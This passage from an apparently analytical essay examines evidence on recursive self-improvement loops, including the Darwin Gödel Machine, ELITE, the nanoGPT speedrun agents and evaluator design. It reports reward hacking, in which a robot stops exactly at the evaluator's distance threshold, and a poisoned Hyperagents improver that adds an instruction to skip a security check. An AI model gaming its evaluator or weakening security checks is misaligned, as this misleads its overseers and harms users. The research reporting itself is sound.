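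Ordinary significance tests could mislead here because each edit affects which parents and failures come later. Rong He therefore used a test that works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that each edit will repair its target. If the choice of failure makes no difference, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The gambler split the dollar evenly among 20 betting strategies, from cautious to bold, and ended with 15 cents.

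Rong He calculates that, with 145 edits, a conventional version of the test would detect a 6-point increase in the target's repair rate 72 percent of the time, and a 10-point increase, which would roughly double the rate, 96 percent of the time. This result from the logs is therefore good evidence that the edits weren't strongly directed.

An edit can be useful without being directed. If all of an agent's failures have one cause and the edit removes it, the task it targets benefits no more than the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine encourages such edits, because it prompts o1 to propose improvements that aren't specific to the failed task, and the agent that writes the code isn't shown the failure. After each of three different failures, from two software projects, o1 proposed letting the agent change a few lines of a file without rewriting all of it, though a human programmer might have drawn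 the same lesson from all three.

Directedness also can't appear if edits can't affect the causes of failure. In one run, Rong He could link only about 17 percent of failures to a measurable fault in the agent's software, such as handing in an empty answer. Suppose edits can affect only these failures, two faults each cause half of them, and o1 always identifies the right fault when there is one. If removing a fault repaired every failure it caused, an edit that removed one would repair its target 17 percent of the time and any other failure 8.5 percent of the time. If removing a fault repaired only a quarter of those failures, the difference would shrink to about two percentage points, too small to detect with 145 edits.

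### How average edits can produce a rising score

The edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run also raised the overall score only slightly, by a mean of 1.1 percentage points. A typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Yet the best score rose by 30 points. To see whether selection alone could explain this, Rong He simulated the archive with edits whose true effects averaged zero but varied as much as in the real runs.

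| SWE-bench run | Mean change per working edit, in points | Best score | Best score in simulations: median (and middle 90 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents edit themselves | +1.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 (0.37–0.65) |
| The original agent makes every edit | −0.7 | 0.39 | 0.44 (0.31–0.59) |
| Every working child replaces its parent | +0.1 | 0.23 | 0.24 (0.23–0.27) |

Selection lets good edits accumulate. In the main run, the effects of edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If that spread stayed the same, five edits in one lineage, each one standard deviation better than average, would add 32 points. The run that kept every working child, whatever its score, made almost no progress in 80 rounds.

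The simulation shows only that selection could have produced these scores. Its inputs came from the same runs, and its range for the main run is wide enough to fit many other outcomes.

These edits are also far from random, even though their average effect on the score is zero. A random change to a program's text nearly always breaks it, but about half the attempts in the main run produced a working agent, and those agents were on average about as good as their parents. EURISKO might have gone much further with a proposer like that. The model has enough foresight to write a change that makes sense, but it can hardly predict whether the change will raise the score.

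In some rounds of the SWE-bench runs, the system skipped the diagnosis and told the agent to fix a fault that the system's designers had named. Those edits changed the score by an average of 0.34 points, about the same as the 0.33 points for edits based on o1's own diagnoses.

### When feedback does direct an edit

In separate experiments, Rong He had small language models revise the written instructions that they would later follow. The model saw a question it had failed, its response and the correct answer. The main experiment tested whether the revision fixed one particular failure, the target, and varied which failure the model saw. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, fixed the target 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw another from the same category (confidence interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, the difference was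 6.7 points and not statistically significant. Rong He wrote down the hypothesis before collecting the data.

So even a small language model can use feedback to target an edit at a particular failure, but fixing that failure doesn't guarantee a better overall score. In an earlier experiment with the same Qwen model, revisions to a short, sound set of instructions fixed 52 percent of the failures the editor was shown, compared with 27 percent of other failures. They also lowered the overall score by 19 points, because on average they fixed about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their length or format, usually after the editor had rewritten the line that controlled both.

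Revisions raised the score when Rong He planted a bad rule in the instructions, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Many failures then had the same cause, which the editor could remove. Three search methods, two of which used eight rounds of revision, gained between 13 and 15 points on new questions by removing the rule. Without a planted rule, none of the three gained even one point.

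Another experiment supports the idea that shared causes can hide useful feedback. An agent that answered questions by writing short programs tended to fail whole families of questions for the same reason. Seeing a failure from the same family helped the editor as much as seeing the target. Seeing one from a different family helped much less. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits could have been useful in the same way, though their small average gains suggest that most weren't.

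### Improvement without test scores

If a model can predict which changes will help, it should be able to improve an agent without testing the results on any task. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried this with a method called ELITE. A language model reads an agent's source code, identifies seven weaknesses and writes a separate fix for each. It then inspects the seven altered programs, decides which fixes would work well together, and combines those in one new agent. Automatic checks reject any agent that doesn't run properly, but the method doesn't use any agent's task results.

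Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley Gödel Machine, which favours agents with successful descendants. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives averages over three runs. The two searches that use scores used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software problems. The other two benchmarks served only as a final check.

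| Method | Task evaluations during the search | Hours | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | none | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | 43.2 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | 800 | 15.7 | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 0 | 4.9 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE's gain is the strongest evidence here against premise 1, because selection by score can't explain it. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined afterward, six of the first seven fixes each raised the score on their own from 60 percent to between 77 and 83 percent, while the other lowered it to 3 percent. By contrast, the edits in Rong He's logs gained at most about one point on average.

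The newer model may account for much of the difference, and part of its advantage may be recall. By 2026, programmers had published many good coding agents, and a model that had learned from their code could recognize what a weak agent lacked. That would still count as foresight for the purposes of premise 1, since the model predicted which changes would help. Foresight based on recall might not work as well on problems that nobody has solved.

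Most of the gain in the same run also came early. The first accepted update brought 21.7 of the 26.7 points, and the next four added five in total, with two setbacks. Progress was more even when Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established agent, and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. Six accepted updates raised the score from 71.7 to 83.3 percent, and the first added just one solved task out of 60.

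ELITE also depends heavily on its automatic checks. Without them, its final score averaged 59.4 percent, slightly below the starting agent's. This suggests that the model cannot reliably foresee the effects of its edits, since it needs a separate program to find out whether the result runs.

### Searches of training code

Most of these loops edit agents rather than the training process. In March 2026, however, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the result improves. This is hill climbing in which a language model proposes the changes. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these 20 reduced the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours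 to 1.80, or by 11 percent.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights efficiently. In the version it used, entrants try to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible, and can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule. According to its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

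According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the runs, the contest's reference optimizer needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record at the start was 3,225. Claude reduced this to 3,100 steps in the first phase, 3,040 in a later one and 2,930 in the last, which is 16 percent fewer than the reference optimizer and 9 percent fewer than the old record.

The late trials didn't clearly yield smaller gains, since the last phase saved more steps than the one before it. But people had published better methods in the meantime, and Claude's final recipe relied on several of them. In a phase that required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Prime Intellect concludes that the agents are very good at tuning and combining known methods but need new human records to keep improving. The agents were also slow to remove components that had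 stopped helping. A thorough round of removal and retuning improved Claude's last recipe by about 20 steps.

A follow-up, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, shows more clearly how returns change over time. Eighteen models worked without internet access in 153 runs. Each run started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The table shows the best results of four models.

| Model | Steps needed after one day | Final result | Total days | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterward |
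|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

Late trials saved much less than early ones. Fable 5 took more than a week to match its first day's saving. Good changes still remained to be found, since people had already claimed a record of 2,600 steps. The slowdown alone is weak evidence about foresight, because even random guessing produces new records less often as it goes on.

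Prime Intellect found that almost all the models arrived at similar winning ideas, and that their ranking barely changed when it gave each model the same number of experiments. So the better models got more from each trial. They repeated borderline experiments, measured how much results vary by chance, and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed.

Fable 5 also did modest planning. When single changes stopped helping, it began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. This planning didn't require strategic self-awareness, because Fable 5 was speeding up a tiny model's training, which was unrelated to its own. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

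The official record history of the nanoGPT speedrun lists four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, calls the agents' contributions relatively shallow. In a later proposal, METR (2026) compares agents and people by cost, including the cost of computing. It estimates that each further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people are better value than the agent. An agent that finds the easy gains cheaply and then slows down, as Fable 5 did, could be better value than people for a small project but not for a large one.

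### Has any system become better at improving itself?

A loop can keep finding good changes for a long time without getting better at finding them. The Darwin Gödel Machine might get better at it, because its agents edit their own code and a better coding agent could make better edits. The self-editing version finished at 50 percent, compared with 39 percent for a version in which the original agent made every edit.

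Rong He found no sign that better agents made more valuable edits. In the main run, the average change in score per edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations, as expected from premise 2. But edits produced a working agent more often with self-editing (49 percent) than with the fixed editor (33 percent). Between the first and second halves of the run, the rate rose from 43 to 55 percent with self-editing and fell from 42 to 23 percent with the fixed editor.

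Self-editing improved the loop by raising the number of usable candidates per attempt. But the success rate started at 43 percent, so it could rise by a factor of at most 2.3. Much of the advantage also came from the fixed editor getting worse as the agents it edited became less like it. Self-editing therefore kept the search working more than it sped it up.

*Hyperagents* (2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the procedure that modifies it in one editable program. This removes an obstacle to recursion, but being able to edit an improver doesn't make it more effective. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines the evidence that improvers get better. It reviews 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 26 of which claim a better improvement procedure.

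Such claims are hard to check because the system and its improver usually change together. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, but any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8 because B has more easily fixed faults. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good although the two are equally effective. The solution is to give both improvers the same starting agent and budget, and compare the agents they produce.

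| Comparison in the 26 studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, same start, budget not clearly matched | 3 |
| Improver allowed to change, compared with improver held fixed | 7 |
| Some other comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The proposed method did better in 22 of the 23 studies that made a comparison, but most of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the improver. The third row includes comparisons like the one between the two versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine. They test whether it helps to let the improver change over a whole run, but the two versions soon work on different agents. *Hyperagents*, which Chen and colleagues assessed separately, also falls short of the strict test because its experiment on new tasks transferred the task-solving agent along with the improver, so either could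 have caused the gain.

Chen and colleagues also show why a rising score and a list of accepted changes are weak evidence. A loop that tries 99 useless proposals on a noisy benchmark will accept about four of them on average, because about four will set a new high score by chance. Its reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. With the noise that Rong He assumed for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rise would be about 6 points, so noise can't explain that system's 30-point rise, but it could explain many smaller ones.

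Real loops can be misled in the same way as EURISKO. One robotics system accepted only changes that passed several tests, but it never completed its target task in 123 rounds. Its evaluator counted the robot's hand as having arrived once it was within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance. In another system, ECG-RSI, gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38 over three rounds, although the error rate on its own feedback data fell by nearly half.

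The audit covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so it leaves out most of the laboratories' internal research automation. An AI assistant did much of the classification and made many errors in a sample that people checked. But a separate human coder reassessed all the comparisons between improvers, so the figures in the table are more reliable than most of the audit's other figures.

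One of the four strict comparisons involves MetaRSI, a system that revises its own improver. Its developers gave the original and revised improvers identical copies of a starting system and equal budgets. The revised improver gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9. This is recursion in the stricter sense, and it doesn't depend on strategic self-awareness. But the comparison covers only one revision, so it can't show a lasting speed-up.

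Two of the other three strict comparisons also favoured the later improver. The AIDE² project, which is not among the 26 studies, ran a similar test. It compared an agent that its system had discovered with one that people had engineered, using each as the improver. The results were 0.780 and 0.782, which the developers call inconclusive.

The last of the four strict comparisons tested an earlier system called STOP. STOP's revised improver did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models. Whether a loop can improve itself may therefore depend partly on its language model, which STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine both leave unchanged.

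## What would a system need before its training sped up sharply?

The table lists seven capacities that might let a system speed up its training, and which part of the improvement rate each would raise.

| Capacity | What it mainly raises | Example in training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a change's effect | Chance that a trial helps | Rejecting a learning rate without a run because it would make training diverge |
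| Planning changes that pay together or later | Average gain | Raising the batch size and the learning rate together |
| Choosing informative experiments | Chance that a trial helps | Moving a suspect batch of data to see whether a fault follows it |
| Remembering past trials | Chance that a trial helps | Not retesting a setting that failed last week |
| A trustworthy measure of improvement | Average real gain | Rejecting a change that scores well only because test answers leaked into the data |
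| Altering training code and obtaining compute | Trials per day | Rewriting a slow data loader, or running on more chips |
| Strategic self-awareness | Nothing directly | Recognizing that a change to the reward would alter its own later behaviour |

Because the three factors multiply, doubling all of them makes improvement eight times as fast.

### A loss spike, with and without a diagnosis

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during a training run. Suppose a language model's loss jumps at step 40,000 and stays high. The team has a saved copy from step 39,000, and replaying the run from there to step 41,000 takes an hour. There are 64 possible causes: 32 batches of data that the model read just before the jump, and 32 settings, such as the learning rate and the precision of the arithmetic. Exactly one of these caused the spike, and changing that one prevents it.

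A blind loop with 64 possible causes to check picks one at random, changes it and replays the run, and it takes 64 trials on average to find the cause of the spike. If the loop keeps a list of what it has tried, the average falls to 32.5. Changing half of the possible causes at once is faster still. If the spike disappears, the cause is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other half. Repeating this on the remaining half each time finds the cause in six trials.

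An engineer who understands training can start with the log and find that one batch produced a gradient 50 times the usual size. The batch may contain corrupted text, or the model may already have become unstable, in which case any batch would have produced a huge gradient. To find out which, the engineer moves the batch 500 steps later and replays the run. If the spike moves with the batch, the batch caused it, and a second replay without the batch confirms the fix. If the spike stays where it was, finding the cause among the other 63 possible causes by repeated halving takes about six more trials. An engineer who suspects the right batch three times out of four therefore needs 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25 trials on average.

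| Method | Average trials |
|---|---|
| Random changes, no record kept | 64 |
| Random changes, no repeats | 32.5 |
| Halving the list of suspects | 6 |
| Diagnosis, then halving if it was wrong | 3.25 |

The diagnosis makes the search about 20 times as fast as blind changes. But most of that speedup comes from repeatedly halving the list of possible causes, which a short script could do without understanding training. The script needs a list that includes the actual cause, and someone must know which changes are safe to make together, since altering 32 settings at once could break the run in another way. Understanding matters more when nobody can write the list in advance.

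Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a real fault of this general kind. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days. The account is self-reported and covers one incident. It shows a model ruling out possible causes and checking the one it found, which didn't require Claude to know anything about its own training.

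### Predicting a result before the run

An hour's replay is practical, but a full run of a large model can take weeks, so a good prediction is much more useful there. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three language models proposed and ran 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions. Five models then predicted each new score from the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change.

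The best of the five models, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82 percent of the changes. Its R², which measures how closely predictions track results on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49. The weakest, Kimi K3, got 69 percent right and had an R² of 0.13. All five underestimated large effects. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that the models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about others'.

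In a simple model that the paper uses, an R² of 0.49 means that the idea a predictor ranks highest brings √R², or 70 percent, of the best idea's gain. If the effects of 100 ideas follow a bell curve, the best is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would average about 1.75. Running that one idea would therefore achieve about as much as running 15 ideas picked at random and keeping the best.

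The test was probably easier than real research, though. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to worsen the score, to get a wide range of results, whereas in a real search every candidate change is meant to help. If testing only changes meant to help halved the variance of the true effects and left the prediction errors the same size, R² would fall to about 0.32, and one run would replace about eight. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, so a researcher with a new task wouldn't know in advance how far to trust the predictions. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

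*TasteVal* (2026) measured how well models predict an experiment's score. It compared their error with the error from assuming that the experiment will score the same as the last one, and with the error that no predictor could avoid. Models have closed half the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by October 2030, with a confidence interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

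A predictor can also do well without a causal model, meaning a usable account of which causes produce which effects in training. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a predictor that was more accurate than much larger general-purpose models and used far less computation, which makes it practical to screen many candidates. But many scores could be predicted from statistics about the task alone. The predictor was better than these statistics at predicting what an individual program would do, but it was weak at predicting which programs would run out of time.

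A causal model should also carry over to unfamiliar kinds of training. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a 2-billion-weight predictor trained on records of past runs. It forecast loss curves in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. On one collection of runs, its average error was 0.123, compared with 0.349 for fitting a standard mathematical curve. But what it had learned about pretraining curves did not transfer to reinforcement-learning runs, where it did worse than assuming that the last observed value would continue.

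### What a record of past trials adds

Memory halved the number of blind trials in the loss-spike example by preventing repeats, but a record of past results can also help rank proposed changes. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 2,600 experimental results from nine research environments. These results had taken over 171,000 hours on H100 chips to produce. The paper tested 13 language models as predictors and found that adding research knowledge could improve the ranking of proposed changes more than switching to another model or letting the same model reason for longer.

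Each of those records took about 65 chip-hours on average to produce, so a loop that throws away its failures wastes much of its compute. Some recent systems keep them. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* describes SkillAdam, which records earlier attempts to edit an agent's instructions, and AlgoEvo, which stores each tested change on a card and turns recurring patterns into general design advice.

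More memory isn't always better. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that as an agent stores more skills, it can have more trouble retrieving the right one and perform worse. A record also goes out of date when the loop changes how it measures success, because the old scores are based on the previous measure.

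### Deciding what to test and when to give up

Some changes may help only in combination, such as a larger batch size and a higher learning rate. With a fixed amount of data, using more examples in each training step means fewer steps, and the model may end up worse. Raising the learning rate alone can make training diverge. Together, the two changes can give the same quality in fewer steps, and each step can be split across more chips.

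Fable 5 tested such pairs in the speedrun experiments. It is less clear whether gradient descent tends to produce planning inside a network. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that it doesn't, because comparing many options takes computation and memory that could be better used for a good set of habits. Commenters replied that a network could combine habits with a little search, much as people solve hard problems by working on subproblems and analogies. The original argument also assumes a fixed amount of computation for each answer. An agent that writes out its reasoning over thousands of steps doesn't have that limit, so it could plan even if no planning happens within a single pass through its network.

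Anthropic tested a more modest form of judgment, the ability to choose the next step in a research session. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked several Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Even if half of all research decisions were detours, a model with these scores would win about 42 percent overall. Anthropic reported these results about its own models, and the judge was also a Claude model.

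Claude did much better on a project with a clear score. Anthropic had agents work on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the stronger model could achieve with correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. Anthropic reported that the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

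Without a clear score, agents have done much worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about how to detect when data no longer resembles what a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper, web access, computing credits and $3,000 to spend on model use. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

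The two agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who graded the papers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and treated the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward.

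A weak test can do more damage than a bad idea because it can lead an agent to abandon a good one. Suppose an idea works, but a small experiment would detect the effect only 30 percent of the time. An agent that gives up after one failure will discard the idea 70 percent of the time and use all its later trials on something worse. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment started with their most original ideas, so each premature rejection moved them to a weaker one.

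The evidence is limited to two papers, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of the progress in leading AI models comes from open-ended research rather than from improving a score that people have already defined. If most of it comes from improving such scores, the rejected papers are weaker evidence of how fast training could improve.

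### Loops stop where their evaluator does

A training loop that proposes good changes can still fail if its test doesn't identify which ones worked. Suppose five of every 100 proposed changes help. A noisy test might pass four of those five, along with 5 percent of the 95 useless changes, or nearly five. More than half of the accepted changes would be useless. If better prediction raises the share of helpful proposals to 30 in 100, the same test accepts 24 helpful changes and three or four useless ones. Better prediction can therefore make up for some noise in the test, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing.

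Pu and colleagues cite a case in which a loop accepted changes based on scores that rose while correctness on outside checks fell. They also describe an experiment on *Hyperagents*, the system whose improver can edit itself. Researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark, which led the improver to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after evolving further on a clean benchmark.

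Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that an agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. In their experiments with a fixed test, the search stalled once the agents were strong, because they all scored about the same. The argument is convincing about selection but too strong as a limit on ability, since training can also produce abilities the test doesn't measure. For instance, language models trained only to predict text also learned to translate. But a training loop can't select for such gains until something measures them.

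Their remedy, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves the evaluator along with the agents.

1. Choose an agent by its descendants' results, as the Huxley Gödel Machine does, and have it edit its own code.
2. Score the new agents with an evaluator that stays fixed for the time being.
3. At set checkpoints, compare the evaluator with rivals that the search has produced, using examples whose correct answers are known.
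4. Replace the evaluator only if a rival is very likely to be better, and then erase every score that the old one gave.

Erasing the old scores mattered, because when the team kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed which agents ranked highest. The checkpoints get farther apart as the search goes on, because every new evaluator means testing agents again.

The team compared the system with a similar search whose evaluator stayed fixed, on the task of writing research papers. With about the same amount of computation, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8 percent of the papers from the fixed search and 38.8 percent of those from the new system. One reviewer came from the new system itself, but without it the rates were still about 26 and 42 percent. Five times as much computation then raised the full panel's acceptance rate by less than two percentage points. On mathematical proofs,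 the system's best agent had a higher average score than a hand-built one (4.33 against 4.07 out of 7) but produced fewer complete proofs.

These results support the idea that a better evaluator can raise the level at which improvement plateaus, though AI reviewers are a doubtful measure of a paper's quality. Iacob and colleagues found that such reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The team also acknowledges that the known answers keep the evaluator accurate only on what those answers can measure.

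A good evaluator doesn't help if the agent can't act on its findings. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the work. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool's recommendation to accept. Since both of the agents' papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the strict reviewer would have recognized a good one.

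### Learning how to learn

*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) explains the plateaus differently. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking or learning, and this position paper divides it into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what an agent knows about its abilities, its tasks and the available ways of learning. Planning is deciding what to learn and how. Evaluation is checking how well the learning went and adjusting the next plan. Metacognition is extrinsic if a fixed procedure written by people carries it out, and intrinsic if the agent does so itself.

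They give two reasons why extrinsic loops stall. A procedure that works in one field may fail in another. For example, a method for learning to reason may rely on questions with known answers, which some fields lack. An agent can also outgrow its procedure, for instance by becoming better at producing solutions than at checking them.

Two of their cases show the difference. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model attempt problems and then trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model doesn't choose the problems or monitor its progress. Voyager, an agent that plays the game *Minecraft*, keeps a library of skills it has written as code, tracks what it can do and chooses its next goal. It did better than versions guided from outside, including one that followed a curriculum designed by an expert. But Voyager never changes how it learns a skill, so even its self-improvement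 is only partly intrinsic.

Voyager's success is evidence that choosing what to learn can help, at least in one game. The general argument supports adaptable loops better than intrinsic ones, because both reasons for stalling apply to fixed procedures. A separate system could monitor an agent and revise its training as the agent improved, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine already does something like this for evaluation. Liu and van der Schaar themselves favour sharing the work between people and agents.

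An experiment could separate the two explanations by starting with a stalled loop and changing one thing at a time. If a better evaluator restarts progress while the learning procedure stays the same, measurement was the obstacle. If progress restarts when the agent can choose its own tasks and methods under the old evaluator, the fixed learning procedure was the obstacle.

### Code, chips and permission

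Faster training code increases the number of trials per day. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

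These figures are self-reported and, according to a footnote, shouldn't be read as real training speed-ups, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that a company has tuned for years can be improved much less. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. The comparison between Claude models on the same task is more informative than either figure alone.

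A system that can rewrite training code also needs permission to run it and chips to run it on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Access to compute also depends on people's decisions. The same post reports that in the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to that class of models fell by 59.2 percent. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the fall.

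An agent with access to resources won't necessarily use them well. In both of Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, the agents spent less than half of their money for model use, although they could see their budgets, were encouraged to spend them and were dissatisfied with their own drafts.

### How much AI research do AI systems do?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude leads a task, at level 4, if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction.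 No measured area had reached level 5, which would include finding the problem and deploying the solution without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Anthropic based this self-reported index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that AI systems may be poor judges of AI work. The index measures who does the work, not how much that speeds up research.

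OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, which could mean that agents plan badly or just that researchers rarely ask them to plan.

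Both companies chose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can't check most of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like these. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect automation in practice, and proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

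The company figures and the rejected papers don't conflict, because they cover different work. The systems are good at building and running experiments toward a goal that someone else has set, but much worse at choosing a worthwhile goal and judging whether a result means anything.

### Does the system have to know that it is in training?

None of the other six capacities requires strategic self-awareness. An engineer or another model can predict what a change to a model's training will do, test the change and install it, and the model being trained needs no information about the process. In one version of Iacob and colleagues' paper-reviewing system, GPT-5.5 proposed edits to agents that ran on a different model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The results were close to those from using GPT-5.5 throughout, and the search used 13 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

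Such arrangements are common enough that *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* classifies systems by what makes the change: the agent itself, a separate "teacher", or both. A teacher needs to know about the system it is improving. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues propose that a fully autonomous self-improver must have a good description of whatever it improves. But having that description counts as self-awareness only if the system knows that it is the thing described.

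This remains true even over many generations. Suppose a model improves its own training code, believing that it belongs to another model. A script then uses the improved code to train a new model and gives it the same assignment. Each generation can then be better at improving the next, and none has to know that it is working on its own successor. The learned optimizers that trained one another in 2021 were a simple real example. So the claim in step 4 that a sharp speed-up requires self-knowledge is wrong, although no known loop of this kind has sped up sharply for long.

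Self-awareness might still help. A model that knows which skills it lacks could ask for suitable training data, and one that recognizes its own training code might realize that improving it would also improve its own later work. But outside tests can also reveal a model's weaknesses, and people can tell it which code to improve. A model can also know its weaknesses without being strategically self-aware. Voyager, for example, tracks its skills without needing to know how the language model behind it was trained.

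A model can also understand its training without having preferences about it. For example, it can explain exactly how a lower learning rate would affect it and have no preference about the rate. The system doesn't have to want to improve for its training to speed up, because the goal can come from an instruction or a score. However, a model that understands its training might be able to influence it.

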